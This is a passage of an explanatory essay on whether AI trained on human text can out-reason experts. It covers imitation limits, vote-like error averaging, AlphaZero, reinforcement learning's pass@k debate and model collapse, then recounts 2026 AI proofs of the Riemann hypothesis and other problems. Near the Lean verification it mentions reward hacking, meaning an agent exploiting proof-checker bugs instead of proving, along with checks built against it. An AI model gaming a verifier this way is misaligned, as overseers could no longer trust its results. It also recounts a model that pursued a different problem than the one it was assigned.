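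The theorems are correct, but neither sets the limit at human level. A human theorist working by thought alone is also processing data, so the same inequality applies to her. The human record also contains far more than any one person has read, let alone worked out. A limit set by the data could therefore be far above what people have learned from it.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

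The imitation argument assumes that predicting human text takes no more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that it can take much more. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone writing the line "54,173,879 = 7,919 × 6,841" can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to factorise 54,173,879 to predict what comes next. A computer can easily multiply two primes of several hundred digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

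Predicting the text of a scientific paper can also take more understanding than writing it. A researcher who reports that a training run with sparse attention ended with a penalty of 3.31 ran the experiment and read the number off a screen. A model that could predict that number from the methods section would understand training better than the researcher does. Similarly, someone who could predict exactly which errors you will make in an exam would probably know the subject better than you do.

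Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They wrote a program that generates sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They showed a language model part of the table along with each sequence, and the model learned to work out the hidden part from the symbols it had seen so far. The generating program contained no method for doing this, because it only had to look up its table.

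They also found a limit to this in a harder version, where a simple rule scrambled a string of bits and the model had to predict the result with some of the original bits hidden. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. An ability may help a model predict text even though no practical amount of training can produce it, as with the large primes.

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept his conclusion but dispute his argument for it. He wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and commenters objected that being human isn't a task with a fixed difficulty, since cleverer people do better at it too. They also pointed out that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular network will reach. These objections don't affect a narrower claim, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement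 after a model passes human level, which is enough to rebut the view that imitation must stop there.

But a model that predicts mistakes well will also make them when it continues a text by a careless author. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress playing a character less clever than she is. For research, developers need the model to reason as well as it can instead of imitating weaker reasoners, and pretraining alone doesn't train it to do that.

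### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, that each has a 60% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 11

which comes to about 75%. With 101 people it is about 98%. If all eleven learned the answer from the same textbook, though, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a vote makes things worse, because the majority of eleven is then right about 25% of the time.

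A language model can do something similar to this vote without being instructed to. Its probabilities reflect how often people give each answer, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among the answers. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%, the model is right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. At temperatures close to zero, it almost always gives the most popular answer. The theorem about imitation applies only at a temperature of 1, where the model copies people's proportions exactly.

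Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They trained small language models on records of up to about a billion online games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and others on games by players rated up to 1,300 and 1,500. At a sampling temperature near zero, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at a rating of around 1,500. A player rated 1,500 should score more than nine points out of ten against one rated 1,000, so the model trained on the weakest players was far better than any of them.

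Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play sensibly for a while and then blunder, but they blunder in different positions, so the most popular move in any one position is rarely a blunder.

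The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Its data were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. Better players are presumably held back by gaps in understanding that they all share, which a vote among them can't fill. The researchers say that their result comes from removing errors and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

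Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work with facts about fictional people and places. They created a hundred artificial "experts", each of whom was right about only a fifth of the facts, and trained a model on what the experts wrote. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common even without a majority.

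People often make the same mistakes, but Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can overcome this if people write more about the subjects they know. Lawyers write more about contracts than cryptographers do, so the most common written claim about contracts may be right even if most people hold the same false belief about them. In an experiment where each expert knew only 1% of the facts but mostly wrote about that 1%, a model that learned from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate.

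AI research meets this condition fairly well, since people who have never trained a network rarely write papers about it. But some errors are common to the whole field. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so the literature makes most methods look more reliable than they are. A model that learned only from papers would share this mistake however many it read.

### Combining what different people know

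One person may know that a company's founder was born in Lisbon but not know the founder's name, while another knows the name but not the birthplace. Neither can match the name to the city, but a model that has read what both wrote can, if it combines the two facts. Unlike in the other cases, nobody in the data gave the right answer, so a vote could not produce it.

Abreu and colleagues tested this as well. Each expert knew one cluster of facts, and the test questions required two facts from different clusters. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts. When it had to answer at once, it got 34% of the combined questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Stating the individual facts in more varied wording raised this only to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right.

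Models that know both facts don't automatically connect them, but reasoning in writing helps a lot. Writing down the intermediate fact turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

Most theory consists of combining existing ideas. The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page, and every theorem follows from them by combining steps that a good student could check. A proof that a sparse-attention rule loses little accuracy might need a lemma from geometry and a trick from cryptography, and perhaps no single researcher has come across both. Models are trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so they have many more pairs of ideas to try. But a million ideas make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, so a system needs some way to tell which ones work. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover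 the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Learning from outcomes

A system can also learn from the results of its own actions instead of from people's answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known example, started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became much stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero also developed many of the concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read them from the numbers inside its network. Because AlphaZero never saw human play, these concepts are probably features of chess and not merely habits of chess players.

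In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations when it considers a move. The researchers compared the continuations it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for directions in its internal numbers that consistently separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

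A useful concept should be teachable, so they then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate and checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates because patterns from human games could explain them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

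Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

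In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened the black king's defences. That weakness made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a trade chess players learn to avoid. The grandmasters called some of these ideas "not natural" even when they admired them.

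The study is small, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, and the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Still, the study is good evidence that a system can discover ideas the best people have missed, and that people can learn at least some of them.

### Where the new information comes from

AlphaZero also shows what is wrong with the argument from information theory. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so the trained network contains hardly any information by Kolmogorov's measure, even though it takes up megabytes. That measure doesn't account for how long a computation takes. Someone with the rules, the program and unlimited time could produce the network herself, so she would gain nothing from being given it, but anyone with limited time would gain a great deal.

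The number 54,173,879 likewise contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, but being told the factors saves the work of computing them. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike the older measures, it can increase when a computer only processes data it already has.

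Running a program can create something worth learning, but this depends on the program. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on the output of three very similar programs, each of which repeatedly updates a row of 64 black and white cells by a fixed rule. One rule produced patterns so simple that the model soon had nothing left to learn. Another produced what looked like noise, and the model made no progress. The third produced shapes that moved and collided in partly predictable ways, and the model kept improving as it trained for longer.

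A proof checker works like the rules of chess. It adds no new facts about the world, because whether a proof is valid already follows from the axioms. But if a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and the checker picks out the only valid one, the model learns which one is valid, which is about ten bits of information that it could not easily have worked out alone.

An experiment can provide information that human text doesn't contain, because its result depends on the world. The data processing inequality assumes that the computer's output is connected to the fact W only through the text X. That assumption is false once an agent trains a network with a new kind of attention and measures the error. An experiment can show whether the new method works on a model a hundred times larger, which human text may not settle.

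The inequality therefore applies only to a system that just reads and thinks, and it limits what that system can know about the world, not how well it can reason from what it knows. An automated AI researcher that runs its own experiments would be no more limited to what it has read than a human researcher is.

### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Language models also learn from outcomes when a verifier scores their attempts during reinforcement learning. Machine learning researchers disagree about whether this training gives the models abilities they lacked, as it did for AlphaZero.

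The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Imagine a test with two problems. A base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt, so its pass@1 is 1%. With 256 attempts per problem, that chance rises to 92%, which is its expected pass@256. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, although it can solve fewer problems.

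In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found something similar in real models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems and tested it at several stages of training.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
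| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did far better than the base model with one attempt, but slightly worse with 256. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, and six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. To check whether the base models were just guessing, they looked at 25 very hard problems that one base model had occasionally solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that its reasoning "remains bounded by that of its base model".

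Later experiments show that training may need to change only a few of a model's word choices to improve its results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small base model with a trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Training had raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of the words and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. The few borrowed words had a large effect on the answers, roughly doubling their length.

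*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. But the study found that longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning.

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might struggle to go further. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the strength of the adjustment for each attempt depends on

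(its score − the group's average score) / (the standard deviation of the scores)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a score of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and training doesn't change the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from exactly the problems it cannot solve.

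They tried to get around this by training models on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model almost never solved, or had not solved at all in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the range of problems a model can solve isn't fixed, but the new ideas came from a teacher, which a system already ahead of everyone else would not have.

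*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using artificial problems that a model could solve by reasoning either forward or backward. Reinforcement learning improved how models used the strategies they already had, but it produced no new ones. Models that started with only one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but their accuracy then levelled off at 50% to 60%. A model that started with both kept improving because it could learn which one suited each problem.

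Other researchers disagree. Cai and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 project called ProRL (for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), in which longer and more carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also describes research in which trained models produced solutions that the base model lacked. According to another review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the emerging view is that the result depends on the problem. Reinforcement learning just makes a model more reliable on problems the base model already solves often, and is more likely to produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability.

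### What it would mean to be bounded by the base model

Suppose Yue and colleagues are right about their models. It would still not follow that reinforcement learning leaves a model at human level.

A base model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so in a sense it can already produce every proof that will ever exist. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they limit the model to a practical number of attempts. Under such a limit, making a solution easier to find can matter as much as creating it. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is too rare to ever happen in practice. If training on shorter proofs raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can then prove a theorem that was previously out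 of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows why tests on short problems could miss the effect. With 256 attempts, a mediocre reasoner can solve a five-step school problem but not a research problem. Once the model starts to succeed at 50-step proofs, it can also learn from those successes and move on to longer ones, which is much closer to how AlphaZero improved.

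The base model's limit can also be higher than a human's, because the model has averaged out many people's errors and can combine facts that no one person knows. If it produces a brilliant proof once in ten thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it do so every time, the result may be better than anything its human sources could have written.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may find it harder than AlphaZero to discover something entirely new. First, a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments, thousands of times in a row. Second, random exploration almost never produces sensible text, so the model has to stay close to the human patterns it learned in pretraining. Those patterns make learning possible, but they also keep the model away from ideas that no person would have tried.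 The researchers suggest better exploration methods, and agents that act in an environment over many turns and learn from the results. Their experiments included neither, and used models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained fairly briefly, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026. AI-generated proofs of open problems are a more direct test, since no human solution existed for the models to imitate.

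### When a model learns from its own output

If people have written too little good text to train on, developers can have models generate more. This risks model collapse, in which quality declines as each new model learns from the output of the last one.

When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model copies this frequency exactly. If it writes a thousand words for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that the rare word won't be among them. A successor that only counts words will then never use it, and neither will any later model. Over many generations, more common words also disappear by chance. Language models do more than count words and usually train on far more text, so the loss is slower, but it still happens. This is an example of the data processing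 inequality, because each generation can lose information about the original text and cannot recover it.

In research, the rare items might be unusual proof techniques or minority opinions that happen to be right. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model in a related way. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when each model answered the same problem 16 times, the base model's answers began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model's in 3.2. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

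Developers can largely prevent the loss of rare items by keeping the original human text in the training data, so that each new model can still learn them. They can prevent a decline in accuracy by checking the output. If a model gets 30% of its proofs right and a proof checker throws out the rest, the next model learns only from valid proofs, which are better than the first model's typical output. AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of chess determined who won each game. Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic data improved language models.

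Checking for correctness doesn't preserve variety, though. If 290 out of 300 valid proofs use the same method, the next model will mostly learn that method. Checking also removes only the errors that the checker can detect. A model that selects its own best work will keep any errors it misses, and in Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people. Human judges who miss the same errors as the model would also keep them.

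### Which parts of AI research supply the feedback

Most of these ways past human level need a test of quality that doesn't depend on human opinion. Some parts of AI research have many such tests. For example, timing a kernel can show that it is faster even if every expert dislikes its design, and agents can run thousands of tests like this. People's beliefs about optimisers therefore don't limit how good an optimiser a system can find this way.

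Proofs about learning algorithms have equally good feedback once somebody has stated the theorem precisely. An AI theorist's explanations are harder to check, but experiments can test many of them. A correct theory of why sparse attention fails on certain texts, for example, should predict which new texts will cause failures. A system could propose a hundred explanations and keep the ones that predict best, including some that no person would have thought of.

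Feedback is much scarcer for methods that matter only in the largest models. A company that can afford four large training runs a year gets only four results, and AlphaZero could not have learned much from four games. For these methods, a system has to rely on small experiments and whatever it can work out from existing human research.

Research judgement lies somewhere in between. A language model trained on the outcomes of past comparisons has beaten experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. AI companies have private records of many experiments, including the failures that never appear in papers, so they could train models on much better evidence than the published literature. But these records cover only the ideas that somebody chose to test, so they can't show whether a question that everyone ignored would have been worth asking.

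## Have AI systems already out-reasoned human experts in theoretical work?

Mathematics is closer to the work of an AI theorist than any other area where AI systems have had major successes. In 2026, these systems settled a series of questions that experts had been stuck on for decades.

The series began in May, when an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about *n* points in a plane. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how the model constructed about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. The difference is too small to see with any number of points a person could draw, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed excess in the exponent. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the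 exponent to about 1.014, which gives about 21% more pairs for a million points.

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Scientific American reported that in September OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, only the second to be solved. In October OpenAI published hundreds of results in one day. Aaronson (2026) put the number at 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, while Williams (2026) put it at 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

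| Month in 2026 | Question | Experts had worked on it since | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (when polynomial formulas can be reversed) | 1939 | False |
| September | Do the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always behave sensibly? | 2000, as a prize problem | No |
| October | Are the textbook methods for 3SUM and shortest paths essentially the best? | 1995 and 1962 | No |
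| October | Unique Games Conjecture (how well computers can approximate hard problems) | 2002 | True |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True |
| November | Are VP and VNP different? | Late 1970s | Yes |
| November | How fast can a Fourier transform be? | 1965 | About *n*√(log *n*) |
| November | How fast can matrix multiplication be? | Late 1960s | About *n*^(9/4) |

### 3SUM and shortest paths

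The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A list of 1,000 numbers contains about 166 million triples, but the textbook method doesn't try them all. It sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inward from both ends for two others that bring the sum to zero. That takes about *n* steps for each number, or about *n*² in total, which is a million steps for a list of 1,000. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network, and the classic methods need about *n*³ steps for *n* places.

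Decades of work had reduced the number of steps only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, such as a power of log *n*. Many computer scientists came to believe that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3 at all. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude discovered.

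This improvement has no practical value. For a million numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the work falls by about 1%. Halving the work on 3SUM would take a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe, even before counting the new method's enormous fixed overhead. But the hypothesis was that no exponent below 2 is possible, so an exponent of 1.9992 refutes it as fully as 1.5 would.

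The refutation matters because researchers had based so much work on these two hypotheses. They had found many reductions, which are ways to solve one problem using a fast method for another. If a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for 3SUM, and 3SUM has none, then B has none either. Researchers used this reasoning to explain why they had made no progress on a long list of problems. One of these, finding triangles in sparse networks, seemed among the most reliably hard. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of it, and the reductions then yielded faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

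Suppose there are two lists of *N* people each and a much smaller number *D* of clubs. The lopsided version amounts to counting how many clubs certain pairs of people share, with one person from each list. A table of the counts for all *N*² pairs is a product of two matrices. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute such tables, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier. His method splits the multiplication into smaller ones, splits those again, and so on, like the branches of a tree. Claude's idea was to follow only the branches needed for the wanted pairs. Each pair needs many branches, but pairs share most of them. With Schönhage's identity, they share enough that the whole computation takes fewer than *N*² operations, which is fewer than it would take to write down the full table.

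An Anthropic employee had told an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic schemes that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found this algorithm, solving the problem first for typical cases and then for all of them. Without any human input, the session ran to 16 million word fragments, which would take someone about eight months of full-time work to read aloud.

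Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked out why the algorithm works, simplified it, replaced one of its reductions with known ones and derived many further consequences. While working with Claude, they also found slightly better exponents, but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model translated the main results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

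### How fast the best possible method is

A new algorithm shows that people had been too pessimistic. In November, OpenAI also proved results about what no algorithm can do, which are usually much harder to get.

The Fourier transform turns *n* measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Computing it directly takes about *n*² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. On October 6 OpenAI published an algorithm that needs very slightly fewer. On November 24 it proved that the transform can be computed in about *n*√(log *n*) operations in the standard model, where each step combines earlier numbers in fixed proportions, and that no method in this model can do better by more than a constant factor. A computer has checked the proof in Lean. Andreas Maier describes the result in *The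 FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026).

For *n* = 65,536 measurements, log *n* (base two) is 16 and √(log *n*) is 4. So *n* log *n* is about 1,049,000 and *n*√(log *n*) is about 262,000, a quarter as large. These formulas leave out constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower on a real computer.

The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices grows like *n*^ω. Since Strassen's first improvement in the late 1960s, researchers had lowered the known upper limit on ω from about 2.81 to 2.372. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. A search like AlphaEvolve's can lower an upper limit, but it can't show that no lower limit is possible, because such a proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of.

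Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had expected any proof that ω is greater than 2 to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. He had also often heard colleagues confidently say that ω is exactly 2. Averaging experts' opinions would have reproduced their mistaken belief that ω is 2, so this is one of the clearest cases of an AI system overcoming an error that many of its sources shared.

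The day before, two companies had solved the same problem within hours of each other. The problem compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large grids, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. This is known as the conjecture that VP and VNP differ. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that permanents need at least about exp(log^(4/3) *n*) operations, and OpenAI then proved a slightly weaker bound of exp(log^(5/4) *n*). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, though far more slowly than 2*ⁿ*, which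 is roughly the number of operations the best known method takes. Two proofs on one day suggest that leading models in general had become able to solve the problem, although knowing that somebody has solved a problem helps others solve it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. If the hypothesis holds, a standard formula gives the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, to within about 1.1 million, and it stays comparably accurate for larger numbers.

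An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in August and failed, but found a new result about the function's zeros. Anthropic described this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November 19, AI had shown that no relevant zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. The next day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

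Few people expected this so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had Claude work with him on a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas combined to give an easy proof of a related result. He then found its right full-scale counterpart. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

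The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Repeated zeros can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

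Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which number theorists have long used to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Studying the primes up to *X* would take a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but he also asked what else the length could have been.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Volunteers checked it within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separate checkers verified every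 step, using an exported copy in which no hidden program could run.

These precautions guard against a form of reward hacking, since an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in a proof checker than to write a proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent attempt this without being asked to. But AI models had become good at finding such bugs, so he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

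People can therefore be almost certain that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet read why. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The draft had passed 250,000 pages, which would take about four years to read full-time at two minutes a page.

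### Better ideas, or just more attempts?

Much of this success seems to come from persistence and breadth of knowledge. The 3SUM algorithm combines tools that are more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success, and might eventually have found the algorithm if they had tried Schönhage's identity. Claude worked through a great deal of unpromising material and found a use for an old paper that people had missed.

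People may also have been closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis than its reputation suggests. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz says the 940-page manuscript still has many problems. If someone can repair it, a person will have found a different and much shorter proof than the one Alpöge announced.

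The source of an idea can also be hard to establish. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI began working on its proof after learning which method the pair were using. OpenAI denied the allegations.

Even so, speed and patience don't seem to fully explain the result. Thousands of mathematicians spent 167 years on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge, who knows the subject very well, found Claude's later steps astonishing. Tao had said in March that solving it would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's description fits the second possibility best. He also calls one of the ideas from the simplified setting new and shocking, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the proof's new ideas. Williams thinks the proof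 is still too long and rough for anyone to judge whether those ideas will be useful elsewhere.

If a proof is hard to follow, that is weak evidence that its ideas are beyond human understanding. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years when OpenAI published one. She told Aaronson, her husband, that it read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining how it applied. Alien reasoning could explain these faults, but a proof badly written by a person can have them too. Claude's 3SUM algorithm became readable after two experts spent a few weeks on it.

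Selective reporting could also make AI look better than it is. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and say little about the ones they fail to solve, so the solved problems might just be those that suit machines. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other result. That is a good answer for this one problem, but nobody knows how many attempts on other problems have failed.

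These results refute the claim that a system trained on human work can't reason better than the people who produced that work, at least for finding proofs. None of the people whose writing Claude learned from could prove the 3SUM result, and Claude proved it without help. The results don't show whether any of the proofs contains a thought that no person could ever have had, because a long enough series of ordinary steps would look the same from outside.

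### Proof without understanding

Many leading mathematicians object to the way companies have pursued these results. In September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that treating famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They said solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

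Their objection is about the value of the proofs, so it gives no reason to doubt that AI systems can out-reason experts at finding them. But it matters for what counts as an AI theorist, because a theorist's job includes explanations as well as proofs. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because they hoped to learn why it was true, but so far they have learned little that they didn't already believe.

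Conferences face the same gap. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, by the program committee. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are made public under their names. The rules don't seem to have deterred many people, since the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for the two previous conferences.

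In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) wants his colleagues to ask what they want to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it. On this view, people would still decide which mathematics is worth doing, even if machines found all the proofs. That role might well be satisfying, but it depends on what people care about and doesn't require them to reason better than the machines.

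Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify his proof enormously, probably soon, and AI systems could do much of that work. But training AI systems to explain proofs is harder than training them to find proofs, because a proof checker can't test whether an explanation helps anyone. The 250,000 pages suggest that in November 2026 AI systems were much better at finding proofs than at explaining them.

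### From mathematics to the theory of AI

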